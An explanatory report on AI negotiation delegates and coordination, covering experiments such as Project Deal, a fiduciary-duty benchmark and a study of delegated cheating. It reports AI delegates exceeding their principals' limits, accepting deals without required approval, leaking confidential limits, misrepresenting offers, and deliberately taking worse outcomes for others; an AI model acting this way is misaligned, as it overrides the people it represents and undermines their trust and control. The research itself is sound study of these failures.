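| Opening offer from a Human-labelled player facing one opponent of each kind | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
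| Average payoff when included | 99.6 pence | 87.3 pence |
| Average payoff per round | 87.9 pence | 72.5 pence |

Players with the AI label earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and less than a third from being left out of deals. They earned less even when all three players agreed. The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds, although the players had plenty of time to see how their opponents behaved.

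Describing the AI as a delegate acting for a person made little difference. The gap was 14.8 pence with that description and 16.0 pence when the AI supposedly acted for itself. The researchers had expected a delegate to fare better, and they cite earlier work, including Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, suggesting that people may be more generous when a human benefits from an AI's earnings. The data don't rule out a modest difference, but a person represented by an AI could evidently get a worse deal even if the other side knows the AI is a delegate.

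This penalty could cancel the benefit of AI help. In the chip game, people who used the Delegate gained about 12% more than people in groups without AI, which is less than the 18% that the label cost here. The comparison is rough because the games differed, and a real AI might bargain well enough to recover some of the loss. The penalty may also shrink as AI becomes common. It was about half as large when two of the three players had the AI label, and groups in which everyone had it earned nearly as much on average as all-Human groups (76.8 versus 80.5 pence).

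People may react differently to a negotiator who uses AI but does the talking themselves. In *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, a dissertation at York University in Toronto, Bahmani (2026) told some negotiators that their partner had trained with AI and might have AI coaching, although no partner had used AI. In a business negotiation between students, women who were told this scored 94 points on average, compared with 112 for women who weren't. Men who were told this averaged 109, compared with 105 for men who weren't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

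The result for women is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047) and only 32 of the 115 negotiators in the analysis were women. A larger experiment with 290 working adults produced a similar pattern. Women's average score fell from 91 to 84 when they heard about the AI, and men's rose from 87 to 93. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but neither change was significant by itself.

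Bahmani had expected that hearing about the AI would make women worry about confirming the stereotype that they are weaker negotiators, and make men feel they had to prove themselves. Neither experiment supported these explanations. In the student experiment, women who heard about the AI planned lower opening offers, which might have explained their lower scores. In the larger experiment, however, their opening offers were no lower.

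## Bargaining left to AI agents

An AI delegate can also handle a whole negotiation by itself and report back with a finished deal. Developers usually call these systems AI agents. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

Suppose the nurse leaves her salary negotiation to a delegate. Her wishes pass through four steps on the way to a contract, and something can go missing at each one:

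1. **Wishes.** She wants more money and dislikes working weekends, but she has never worked out how much pay she would give up to avoid them.
2. **Instructions.** She types "get me the best salary you can", which leaves out weekends altogether.
3. **Bargaining.** The delegate gives way too early, or tells the recruiter the lowest salary she would take.
4. **The deal.** The delegate accepts $83,000 with alternate weekends. She finds out about the weekends afterwards, when it may be too late to refuse.

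A more skilful delegate can't make up for what she left out of the first two steps, because it would only pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

These early losses can be larger than the later ones. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they like to read. Their AI delegates then traded the books. Each person had also ranked ten books, and the delegate's ranking put 61% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trading itself went well, and most of the shortfall came from what the delegates didn't know about their principals.

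### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and the answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone.

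The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought the man it represented the same snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste well, but a short interview had missed that he had the board.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two versions, including the one whose deals people carried out, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference until the end.

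| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No (p = 0.057) |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | No |

Each price difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The estimates may partly reflect better choice of trading partners, since the delegates decided whom to deal with.

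Much of what Opus users gained seems to have come from other people. If both sides use Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel out, leaving the price 23 cents higher. The extra deals may also have been ones that Haiku users missed, since the real market, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the four markets together produced 782, or about 196 each.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4.

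The evidence that people can't tell the difference is weaker than those ratings suggest. Only the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other could compare the two. When they ranked everything they had bought and sold in each market, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could be due to chance, but a sample this small would usually fail to detect a real preference of that size. A difference of $2.50 on a second-hand toy may also be too small to care about. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so strangers with more at stake might examine their deals more closely.

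Some people asked their AI agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, which explains nearly all of the difference.

### Who writes the instructions

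A second experiment found large differences between delegates even though the people they represented all wanted the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for delegates bargaining over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a joint surplus of $4,000. Each person wrote one set of instructions for buying and one for selling, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus depended only on how much of the surplus their delegates won.

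*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that outcomes varied at least as much when AI delegates bargained as when people bargained with each other directly, even though the delegates had the same goal and the same facts. When each delegate faced many opponents, some people's delegates consistently did better than others'.

The content of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in outcomes. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote them, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, even though the delegates had no information about these characteristics. The researchers argue that no set of instructions can cover every situation, so people write for the situations they anticipate, and their habits and biases affect what they write. For example, someone who dislikes conflict might tell the delegate to meet the other side halfway.

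The researchers use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to write instructions that make an AI pursue one's goals effectively. It may be a different skill from bargaining, because some characteristics that predicted good results when people bargained in person predicted worse results when an AI bargained for them.

In Project Deal, by contrast, tough instructions made no detectable difference. But Anthropic tested only aggressiveness, while the 63% covers everything in the instructions, including opening offers, limits and when to walk away. Asking prices are part of the instructions too, and Project Deal's sellers did better when they gave higher ones. Claude also interviewed everyone and the answers went into a standard set-up, so a poor writer could still end up with usable instructions. A seller in Project Deal could have several interested buyers, whereas the Toyota's buyer and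 seller had only each other, which left more room for tactics to move the price.

Other experiments also suggest that tone matters less than substance. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) describes 1,049 games in which one AI agent asked another for money. Rewording the request did not change the outcome. The choice of model holding the money explained about half of the variation in the amount transferred, while the choice of model asking for it explained about 2%. Without the most extreme models, these figures were 22% and 4%.

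By contrast, telling a delegate how patient to be can matter a great deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), both delegates' instructions specified how quickly a deal would lose value with delay. These settings explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides split the gain. A company can choose its delegate's setting freely, however much it would actually lose from delay.

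Imas and colleagues also found that a better model made little difference, whereas it made more of a difference in both of Anthropic's projects. When Anthropic replayed the book market dozens of times, the model affected outcomes more than the instructions did. The results may differ because a detailed plan for selling a Toyota leaves the model few decisions to make, while "find me a book I'd like" leaves it nearly all of them.

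### Warm and dominant delegates

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) compared bargaining styles through a competition. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that all used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and every agent negotiated with every other. The version published in *PNAS* in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

In one task, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In the others, a landlord and tenant or a recruiter and job candidate negotiated several terms and could both gain by trading concessions. The researchers had a model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and examined dominance separately.

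Warm delegates reached deals more often. In the tasks with several terms, they also created more total value and won more for themselves. But among completed deals alone, warm delegates won less than cold ones, and their advantage in creating value was no longer detectable. Dominant delegates claimed more in the deals they made.

A warm delegate can earn more in total than a cold one while getting worse terms in each deal. Suppose the warm delegate reaches a deal in 90 of 100 negotiations and gains $10 from each, while the cold one gains $13 per deal but reaches only 60. The warm delegate earns $900 and the cold one $780. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics, and other delegates kept walking away from it. Another, "Therapist 2.0", did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get as much as it could.

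The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by listing its aims, weighing each issue and setting the point at which it would walk away. Some other agents did well by sending messages that tricked their opponents into revealing private information.

Participants chose their own styles, so the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. The advantage of warmth also depends on how readily the other side walks away, because coldness does little harm when the other delegate is determined to reach a deal. In Project Swap, delegates told to be tough did slightly better, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026).

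### Comparison with people and with theory

AI delegates can match people's results while bargaining quite differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 2026) had 216 people play the game of trading coloured chips, then gave language models the same starting chips and values. They also tested a conventional program built for the game. It estimated how likely each opponent was to hold each possible set of values and updated those estimates after every response.

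The program chose the offer with the highest expected gain, which is the gain multiplied by the chance of acceptance. It would choose a 30% chance of gaining $3 (worth 90 cents on average) over a 95% chance of gaining 80 cents (worth 76 cents).

| Players | Share of possible gain | Typical offers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | Looked fair, but others often declined them |
| GPT-4o | 62% | Cautious and generous, and usually accepted |
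| Conventional program | 74–80% | Self-interested, and often declined |

The first two figures come from the version with three colours, while the program's figure covers all versions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than GPT-4o. Each kind of player bargained only with its own kind, so the results don't show what happens when a generous language model faces a program that makes self-interested offers. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

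Liang and Xu compared nine newer models with a theoretical benchmark. In each of 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how well the product would sell. The benchmark was an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, given what it knows.

The delegates reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gain, before accounting for delay. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and in the experiment each extra round reduced a deal's value. For example, if each round of delay reduced the value by 10%, a gain of $100 would be worth $81 in the third round. Delay wiped out between 21% and 34% of the possible gain. The researchers treat this loss as a stress test, and it could be much smaller in practice because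 AI delegates can exchange several offers in seconds.

The weakest group of models accepted contracts that left one side with a loss in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A simple calculation before signing would catch such contracts, and Liang and Xu recommend automating it for weaker models.

A stronger model didn't always win a larger share. When both sides used models from the same provider, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model got only 27% of the gain when selling to other companies' models. Both models in Project Deal came from Anthropic, so the project can't show that paying for a stronger model would help against another company's agent.

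### What a delegate owes its principal

Price alone doesn't show whether an AI delegate served its principal well. Under American law, people who act for others owe them duties, and *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turned five of these into a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Each delegate handled simulated disputes and sales, such as a refund or a medical bill, for a principal who had set limits and could answer questions.

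Suppose the nurse's delegate may accept $82,000 or more by itself, must ask her about anything between $78,000 and $82,000, and must never accept less than $78,000. The last column covers the 17 models Liu tested.

| Duty | A failure in the nurse's case | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Accepting $76,000 | Went beyond the limit in 1–26% of negotiations |
| Obedience | Accepting $80,000 without asking her | Acted without required approval in 2–23% |
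| Confidentiality | Telling the recruiter that she would take $78,000 | Revealed the limit in 2–80% |
| Candour | Asking her to approve an offer that the hospital hasn't made | Did something like this in 0–27% |
| Diligence | Giving up when the recruiter refuses to move, though a manager could help | Took the matter higher in 56% of such cases on average |

Liu counted a negotiation as a faithful success if it had the right outcome and no breach of the first three duties. The models achieved this between 6% and 75% of the time, compared with 92% for a simple program with fixed rules. The models that made more deals also tended to be more faithful, but 48% of all their deals involved at least one breach.

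Nearly all the models revealed their client's limit more often than they broke it. In one negotiation with an internet company that had offered a $140 credit, the delegate asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would complain if she got less than $145. She got exactly $145, as was bound to happen in this test, because the other side was a program that always offered the limit once it knew it. Adding one sentence that revealed the limit cut the rule-based delegate's average share of the available gain from 70% to zero.

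That opponent is harsher than current AI bargainers, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Liu also tested only models that anyone can download, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, so the best commercial models may do much better. Liu tried safeguards on only one model, with disappointing results. A checklist of duties didn't significantly improve its faithful success. Software that blocked unauthorised deals stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't read messages, so it couldn't stop the model from revealing secrets.

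AI delegates may be disloyal to their principals in ways that look considerate. According to 凤凰网, some of the more cooperative delegates in Project Swap deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that everyone would take one home. An employee might approve of this in a book swap with colleagues, but a nurse probably wouldn't approve of a delegate that accepted a lower salary to help the hospital's budget.

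Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how to serve a client without disregarding the other side's interests. The 凤凰网 report, based on the same *Financial Times* story, adds that the company is considering how often an agent should check with its user and how much it should distrust the other side's agent. Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the task and the rules. This would make it easier to tell whether an agent had exceeded its authority, but the document wouldn't include wishes the user forgot to mention.

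### Unequal delegates

If better delegates get better terms, people who can afford them may gain at the expense of people who can't. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study that found wide differences in skill between delegates and called bargaining between them "an inherently imbalanced game". Someone who paid Project Deal's $2.45 penalty on each of 50 purchases a year would lose about $120. People who don't notice such losses have no reason to switch to a better delegate.

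Giving everyone the same model wouldn't remove the gap if some people write better instructions. Interviewing users, as Anthropic did, might narrow it by relying less on how well they write. Nobody has yet directly compared interviews with letting people write their own instructions.

The main reply is that bargaining is already unequal. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that AI delegates could give ordinary people the kind of help that mostly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Vaccaro, quoted in the 凤凰网 report, says capable models could help people who have no time to learn negotiation and no money to hire someone, but could also strengthen existing advantages if the best models go mainly to people with the most resources.

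Which of these happens depends on how much each person gains compared with bargaining as they do now. Suppose the nurse and a senior surgeon each negotiate separately with the hospital over how to split a $10,000 surplus. Without AI, the nurse gets $2,000 and the surgeon, who has a lawyer, gets $6,000. If a cheap AI delegate raises the nurse's share to $4,000 and an expensive one raises the surgeon's to $7,000, the gap between them falls from $4,000 to $3,000, even though the surgeon has the better delegate. If the hospital then adopts a stronger delegate than either of theirs, both could lose what they gained.

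Nobody in Project Deal bargained for themselves, so its results don't show whether Haiku's users did better or worse than they would have alone.

People also need permission to use their AI delegates. Websites can ban automated visitors in their terms of service and block them, often without saying so. Pattison and colleagues propose that people who are entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through a delegate. The delegate would have to disclose whom it acts for, and the website would have to disclose its policy and restrict access only as much as needed to prevent a specific harm. Without such a rule, a shop could use AI to set its terms while refusing to deal with its customers' AI.

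Wider access to AI delegates would do less to reduce inequality if cheaper delegates were also less loyal to their users. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests a delegate may also serve. If companies fund delegates as OpenAI funds ChatGPT, with ads only on the cheapest plans, the people who pay least may get delegates that also serve advertisers.

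## How assistants could help or hinder coordination

Coordination means fitting people's choices together, such as agreeing on a time to meet or spreading cars across several roads. An assistant can help its user and still make coordination worse, because the best choice for one person often depends on what everyone else does.

Suppose a thousand people drive to work each morning by one of two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. Road B takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. Each driver asks an assistant which road to take.

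| What the assistants do | Cars on A | Cars on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend A to everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 30 | – | 30 |
| Find each user's quickest route | 750 | 250 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Minimise the average trip | 625 | 375 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 24.4 |

If every assistant recommends A, the advice is bad, because a driver who switched to B would arrive sooner, in about 20 minutes. Everyone gains if the assistants instead find each user's quickest route. Reducing the average further, to 24.4 minutes, is harder, because 625 drivers would each save 2.5 minutes but the other 375 would each take 2.5 minutes longer.

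A purely loyal assistant would refuse that last arrangement, because a driver on B could save almost 5 minutes by switching to A. The switch would add slightly more than 5 minutes to the other drivers' combined travel time, but each of them would lose or gain only about a second. If every assistant is purely loyal, drivers keep switching until both roads take 25 minutes.

The drivers face a collective action problem, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. If they took turns, with each driver using B three days in eight, everyone would average 24.4 minutes instead of 25. But each driver would be tempted to take A on those three days. Cooperating would save only 38 seconds per trip here, but the benefit can be enormous for problems such as pollution.

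### Assistants that are loyal to their users

Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants could worsen collective action problems even if each one serves its user perfectly. People often hold back from selfish choices because of social norms or concern for their reputation, but an assistant may not. One of their examples is a neighbourhood fireworks show that people can see well from the street. If someone asks how to save money, an assistant might say they don't need to buy a ticket. If enough people get that advice, there may be no show next year.

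The law already settles some of these problems, such as whether to pay for things in shops. Developers can build such laws into an assistant as fixed limits. Gabriel and colleagues add that companies would need to face penalties, so that none could attract users with an assistant that breaks the rules for them. They doubt that anyone could write a similar list of rules for cases like the fireworks, where the right choice depends on the setting and on what other people do.

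Loyal assistants risk doing more harm where people now restrain themselves out of consideration for others. Most drivers, by contrast, already take the quickest road they know, so loyal assistants might just help them reach the 25-minute result sooner. Current assistants are also not always so single-minded, since some delegates in Project Swap accepted worse books for the sake of other people.

### When assistants give the same advice

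The 30-minute traffic jam, by contrast, can happen when a thousand assistants all send their users to A because they use the same model and the same traffic data. The next morning, they may all recommend B because A was jammed and B was empty the day before. B would then take 40 minutes.

Fixing this requires no sacrifice from anyone. Each assistant could choose at random, picking A three times in four, which would put about 750 cars on A and keep most trips within half a minute of 25 minutes. Alternatively, users could share their planned routes, as Gabriel and colleagues suggest for reducing congestion. Loyal assistants have good reason to cooperate because their own users benefit.

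Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice can make people's choices more alike. That is harmless, and often useful, when a question has one correct answer. It could be a problem when too many people choose the same thing, such as a restaurant on Saturday night. The experiment measured how similar people's choices were, but not the effects of this kind of crowding.

Assistants that know their individual users better might reduce the crowding. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that most dating and freelance-work platforms show everyone the same "best" options, which can leave many people unmatched. Economists have long known of better matching methods, but these require each person to rank a huge number of options. An assistant could produce the ranking from a conversation about what its user wants, and different users would then pursue different options.

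Assistants can also react to one another too quickly for people to step in. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about a trillion dollars of market value in 15 minutes and regained most of it within the next 20. Many experts blame trading programs whose sales set off more sales. An automatic pause in trading ended the cycle, and Gabriel and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for systems of interacting assistants.

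### Delegation, honesty and cooperation

If people behave well partly because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, delegation could weaken that restraint. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so reporting all sixes paid the most. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a machine do it, and varied how people instructed the machine.

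| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose the examples that the machine would learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to. The results were very similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did. That makes it less likely that people cheated just because the researchers had pushed them to delegate.

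The results were milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most users of assistants do. When 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two. Human agents carried out only 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across two tasks, although refusing cost them money. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

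In the second task, which was closer to everyday life, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than they asked human agents to declare (85.0%). Machines followed about 60% of requests to declare nothing.

An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, did more to stop the models from cheating than a general reminder about honesty. But a company can't write such a ban for every kind of cheating. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current assistants may behave differently. However, the three newer models were harder to restrain than GPT-4, which suggests that models don't automatically get better at refusing requests to cheat with each generation.

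These tasks measured honesty, not cooperation. Nobody in the die task had to rely on anyone else, and Köbis and colleagues note that it left out possibilities such as collusion. They also cite an experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) in which delegating to artificial agents made people more willing to contribute in a game where a group has to avert a shared loss. A plausible reason is that people who write instructions in advance think about a general policy, without the temptation they would feel when deciding on the spot. For example, a driver might sincerely tell an assistant to take turns on B, but choose A when running late.

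Delegation may help when people state a fair rule in advance and the assistant follows it. It is more likely to do harm when people state only a goal, such as "save me money", and leave the assistant to work out how.

### The case for cheap bargaining

Assistants might also solve collective action problems by making agreements much cheaper. In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute over smoke privately. The factory would pay the neighbours to put up with the smoke, or they would pay the factory to stop, depending on who had the legal right and who cared more. In practice, people have to find each other, negotiate terms and enforce the result. The costs of doing this, which economists call transaction costs, can easily exceed what a deal is worth.

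The drivers have this problem. Suppose they all value a minute at 20 cents. Each driver on A could pay 37.5 cents, and each driver on B could receive 62.5 cents. Everyone would then be as well off as if the trip took 24.4 minutes, a gain of 12.5 cents each over a 25-minute trip. Nobody would negotiate with 999 other people for 12.5 cents, but the drivers' assistants might do it in seconds.

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make searching, negotiating and enforcing agreements far cheaper. People want to finish bargaining because their time is valuable, but an agent uses only computing power, so it can negotiate with many sellers at once for months. Agents could also ask questions that people find awkward. A job applicant may not dare to ask about maternity leave, but if every applicant's agent asks every permitted question, asking reveals nothing about the applicant.

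In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier describes assistants that bargain on people's behalf. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a family's assistant sets a high price for letting diesel trucks use their street because their child has asthma. A delivery company's agent then pays the fee or takes another route, while a neighbour in labour can use the street for free. In another, the assistants of 10,000 residents immediately form a group to bargain with a factory that wants to increase its emissions.

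In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funding agency, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs and imagines agents that find partners, negotiate and check compliance on people's behalf.

Some of this effort is useful, however. A carefully written job application used to show that the applicant was seriously interested, partly because it took an evening to write. Shahidi and colleagues point to evidence that employers now receive large numbers of AI-written applications, which makes it harder to pick the right person. They expect some platforms to restore some barriers, for example by charging people to post.

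Easier coordination can also help groups whose aims harm other people. Pattison and colleagues hope that assistants will find customers with the same grievance and organise a joint complaint or a mass departure, but they also warn of collusion. Tools that help tenants act together could also help landlords agree to raise rents. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software, over an alleged scheme of this kind.

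### Private preferences and holdouts

An agent has to know what its user wants before it can bargain well. Shahidi and colleagues write that people can't put all their preferences into words, and that the agent can misunderstand the ones they do express. They expect agents to do better for someone selling a house, who mainly cares about price and speed, than for someone buying one, who may also care about schools, noise, light and other things. Even when the goods were books, as in Project Swap, the agents had only a rough idea of their users' tastes.

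People also have reasons to hide what they want. A driver who would take B for 50 cents might have an assistant insist on $2. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, and it isn't certain in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal unless someone risks trading at a loss or an outsider adds money. Faster bargaining doesn't remove this limit, because the limit comes from secrecy.

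The problem grows when a deal needs many people's consent. Krier considers a developer who needs every homeowner on a street to agree, any one of whom could demand an absurd price. He proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software then makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every owner receives the same amount. He argues that owners would do best to answer honestly, since an exaggerated figure might prevent the deal and wouldn't increase their own payment.

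That argument doesn't work if everyone must agree. Suppose nine owners would accept $5,000 and the tenth wants $20,000. If everyone receives the same amount, the developer has to pay all ten $20,000, for a total of $200,000. A project worth $150,000 to the developer would then fail, although paying each owner their own figure would have taken only $65,000. Because the tenth owner's figure sets everyone's payment, that owner may also gain by exaggerating it. Letting a majority decide would prevent this, but some owners would then have to accept less than they wanted.

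Krier's other remedies include charging people a percentage of whatever price they claim, and making those who block a project compensate the people who lose out as a result. These could discourage bluffing, but somebody would need the power to collect the money, which would make the arrangement look more like a tax than a voluntary bargain.

Assistants may also win by refusing to compromise. Gabriel and colleagues imagine Rita, who loves Japanese food, and Robert, who prefers Italian. If Rita's assistant commits first to the sushi restaurant and can't back down, Robert's has to give in or the two won't have dinner together. The most useful assistant for its own user may therefore be the one that commits fastest and most firmly. But Robert could feel coerced and gradually come to trust Rita less. If both assistants commit at once to different restaurants, Rita and Robert won't have dinner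 together at all.

A deal can fail even without hard bargaining. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two. They will never agree, however easily they can communicate.

### Promises that people can break

The drivers' deal also needs a way to stop people from breaking it. Suppose 200 drivers promise to take B every day. The assistants of the other 800 would send 750 of them to A and 50 to B, and every trip would still take 25 minutes.

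A larger group could do better. If 800 drivers took turns so that 375 of them took B each day, they would average 24.8 minutes. But the 200 who refused to join would take A every day and arrive in 22.5 minutes, so each member would have a reason to leave.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in a mathematical model of companies that replace workers with AI. Workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces spending across the industry, but the company that lays off the worker bears only part of the loss. Suppose there are ten equal companies, and replacing one worker costs them a total of $100 in lost sales. A company deciding alone would consider only its own $10 loss. If six companies agreed to decide together, they would consider their combined $60 loss but still ignore the $40 lost by the other four.

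In the model, only an agreement among all the companies removes the problem, but each company would gain by breaking it. Companies also can't easily check how much of a rival's work is automated. The paper therefore concludes that bargaining would fail even without transaction costs. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions about spending, but it shows why low transaction costs may not be enough for bargaining to succeed.

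An experiment with AI agents shows how much enforcement can matter. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a small board of red and blue squares. One agent held red chips and the other blue, and each had to give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. They could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises.

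Across six models, agents failed to keep an average of 32% of their promises. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models, though some agents failed because they had run out of chips. The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game, and a program carried out the contract automatically. This raised the agents' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

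The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the automatic contract, and 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model judged which moves it covered. Agents seem to have relied too much on the ordinary-language contracts, since they made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. The six models were older or smaller ones, and each played only against a copy of itself, so newer agents from different companies might behave differently.

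A public authority can sometimes enforce an arrangement that a private deal can't. If the town charged $1 to use road A, loyal assistants would send 625 cars there without a deal, because the dollar exactly offsets the five minutes saved. If the town then shared the money equally among all thousand drivers, each would get 62.5 cents. Drivers on A would pay 37.5 cents overall and drivers on B would gain 62.5, as in the private deal, but nobody could profit by staying out of the arrangement. To set the toll, the town would need to know roughly what people's time is worth. *The AI Layoff Trap* recommends a tax on automation for much the same reason, and Krier accepts that courts would still have to enforce the contracts agents make.

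### Who starts with what

Making bargaining easier doesn't settle who should have to pay whom. If a factory has the right to pollute, its neighbours must pay it to stop, but if they have the right to clean air, the factory must pay them. Krier recognises that how these rights are first assigned affects who ends up richer, and so what people can afford to bid for later. His example is a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. Krier would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics.

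The same issue arises on the road. If richer drivers value a minute at $1 and poorer drivers at 10 cents, a market in road space will tend to put the poorer drivers on B every day. They accept the payment voluntarily and may be glad of it, but the price depends on how much money people have as well as how much they need to arrive early. Krier suggests that the state could pay for basic agents, and that people could settle some community questions by equal votes instead of payments.

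Wyse and colleagues also tested unequal games, in which one agent could reach the goal alone while the other needed help. The automatic contract raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. But when agents bargained over points instead of moves, the contract gave points to only one of them in 39% of these unequal games. Automatic enforcement doesn't make an agreement fair, and the weaker agent's result depended a good deal on what the two could bargain over.

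### How the Habermas Machine works

Instead of representing one side, an AI can help a group find a position that most of its members accept. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team described in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works. Here are the steps for a group discussing whether to charge cars for using road A:

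1. Each person privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by the opinion that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in an election and shows the group the winning drafts, which people then rank themselves.
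5. People criticise the winning statement, the system drafts and ranks revised versions, and the group votes again.

The system uses rankings, not scores, partly so nobody can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. The simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. A single draft from the language model, without the predicted votes, would probably have won less support.

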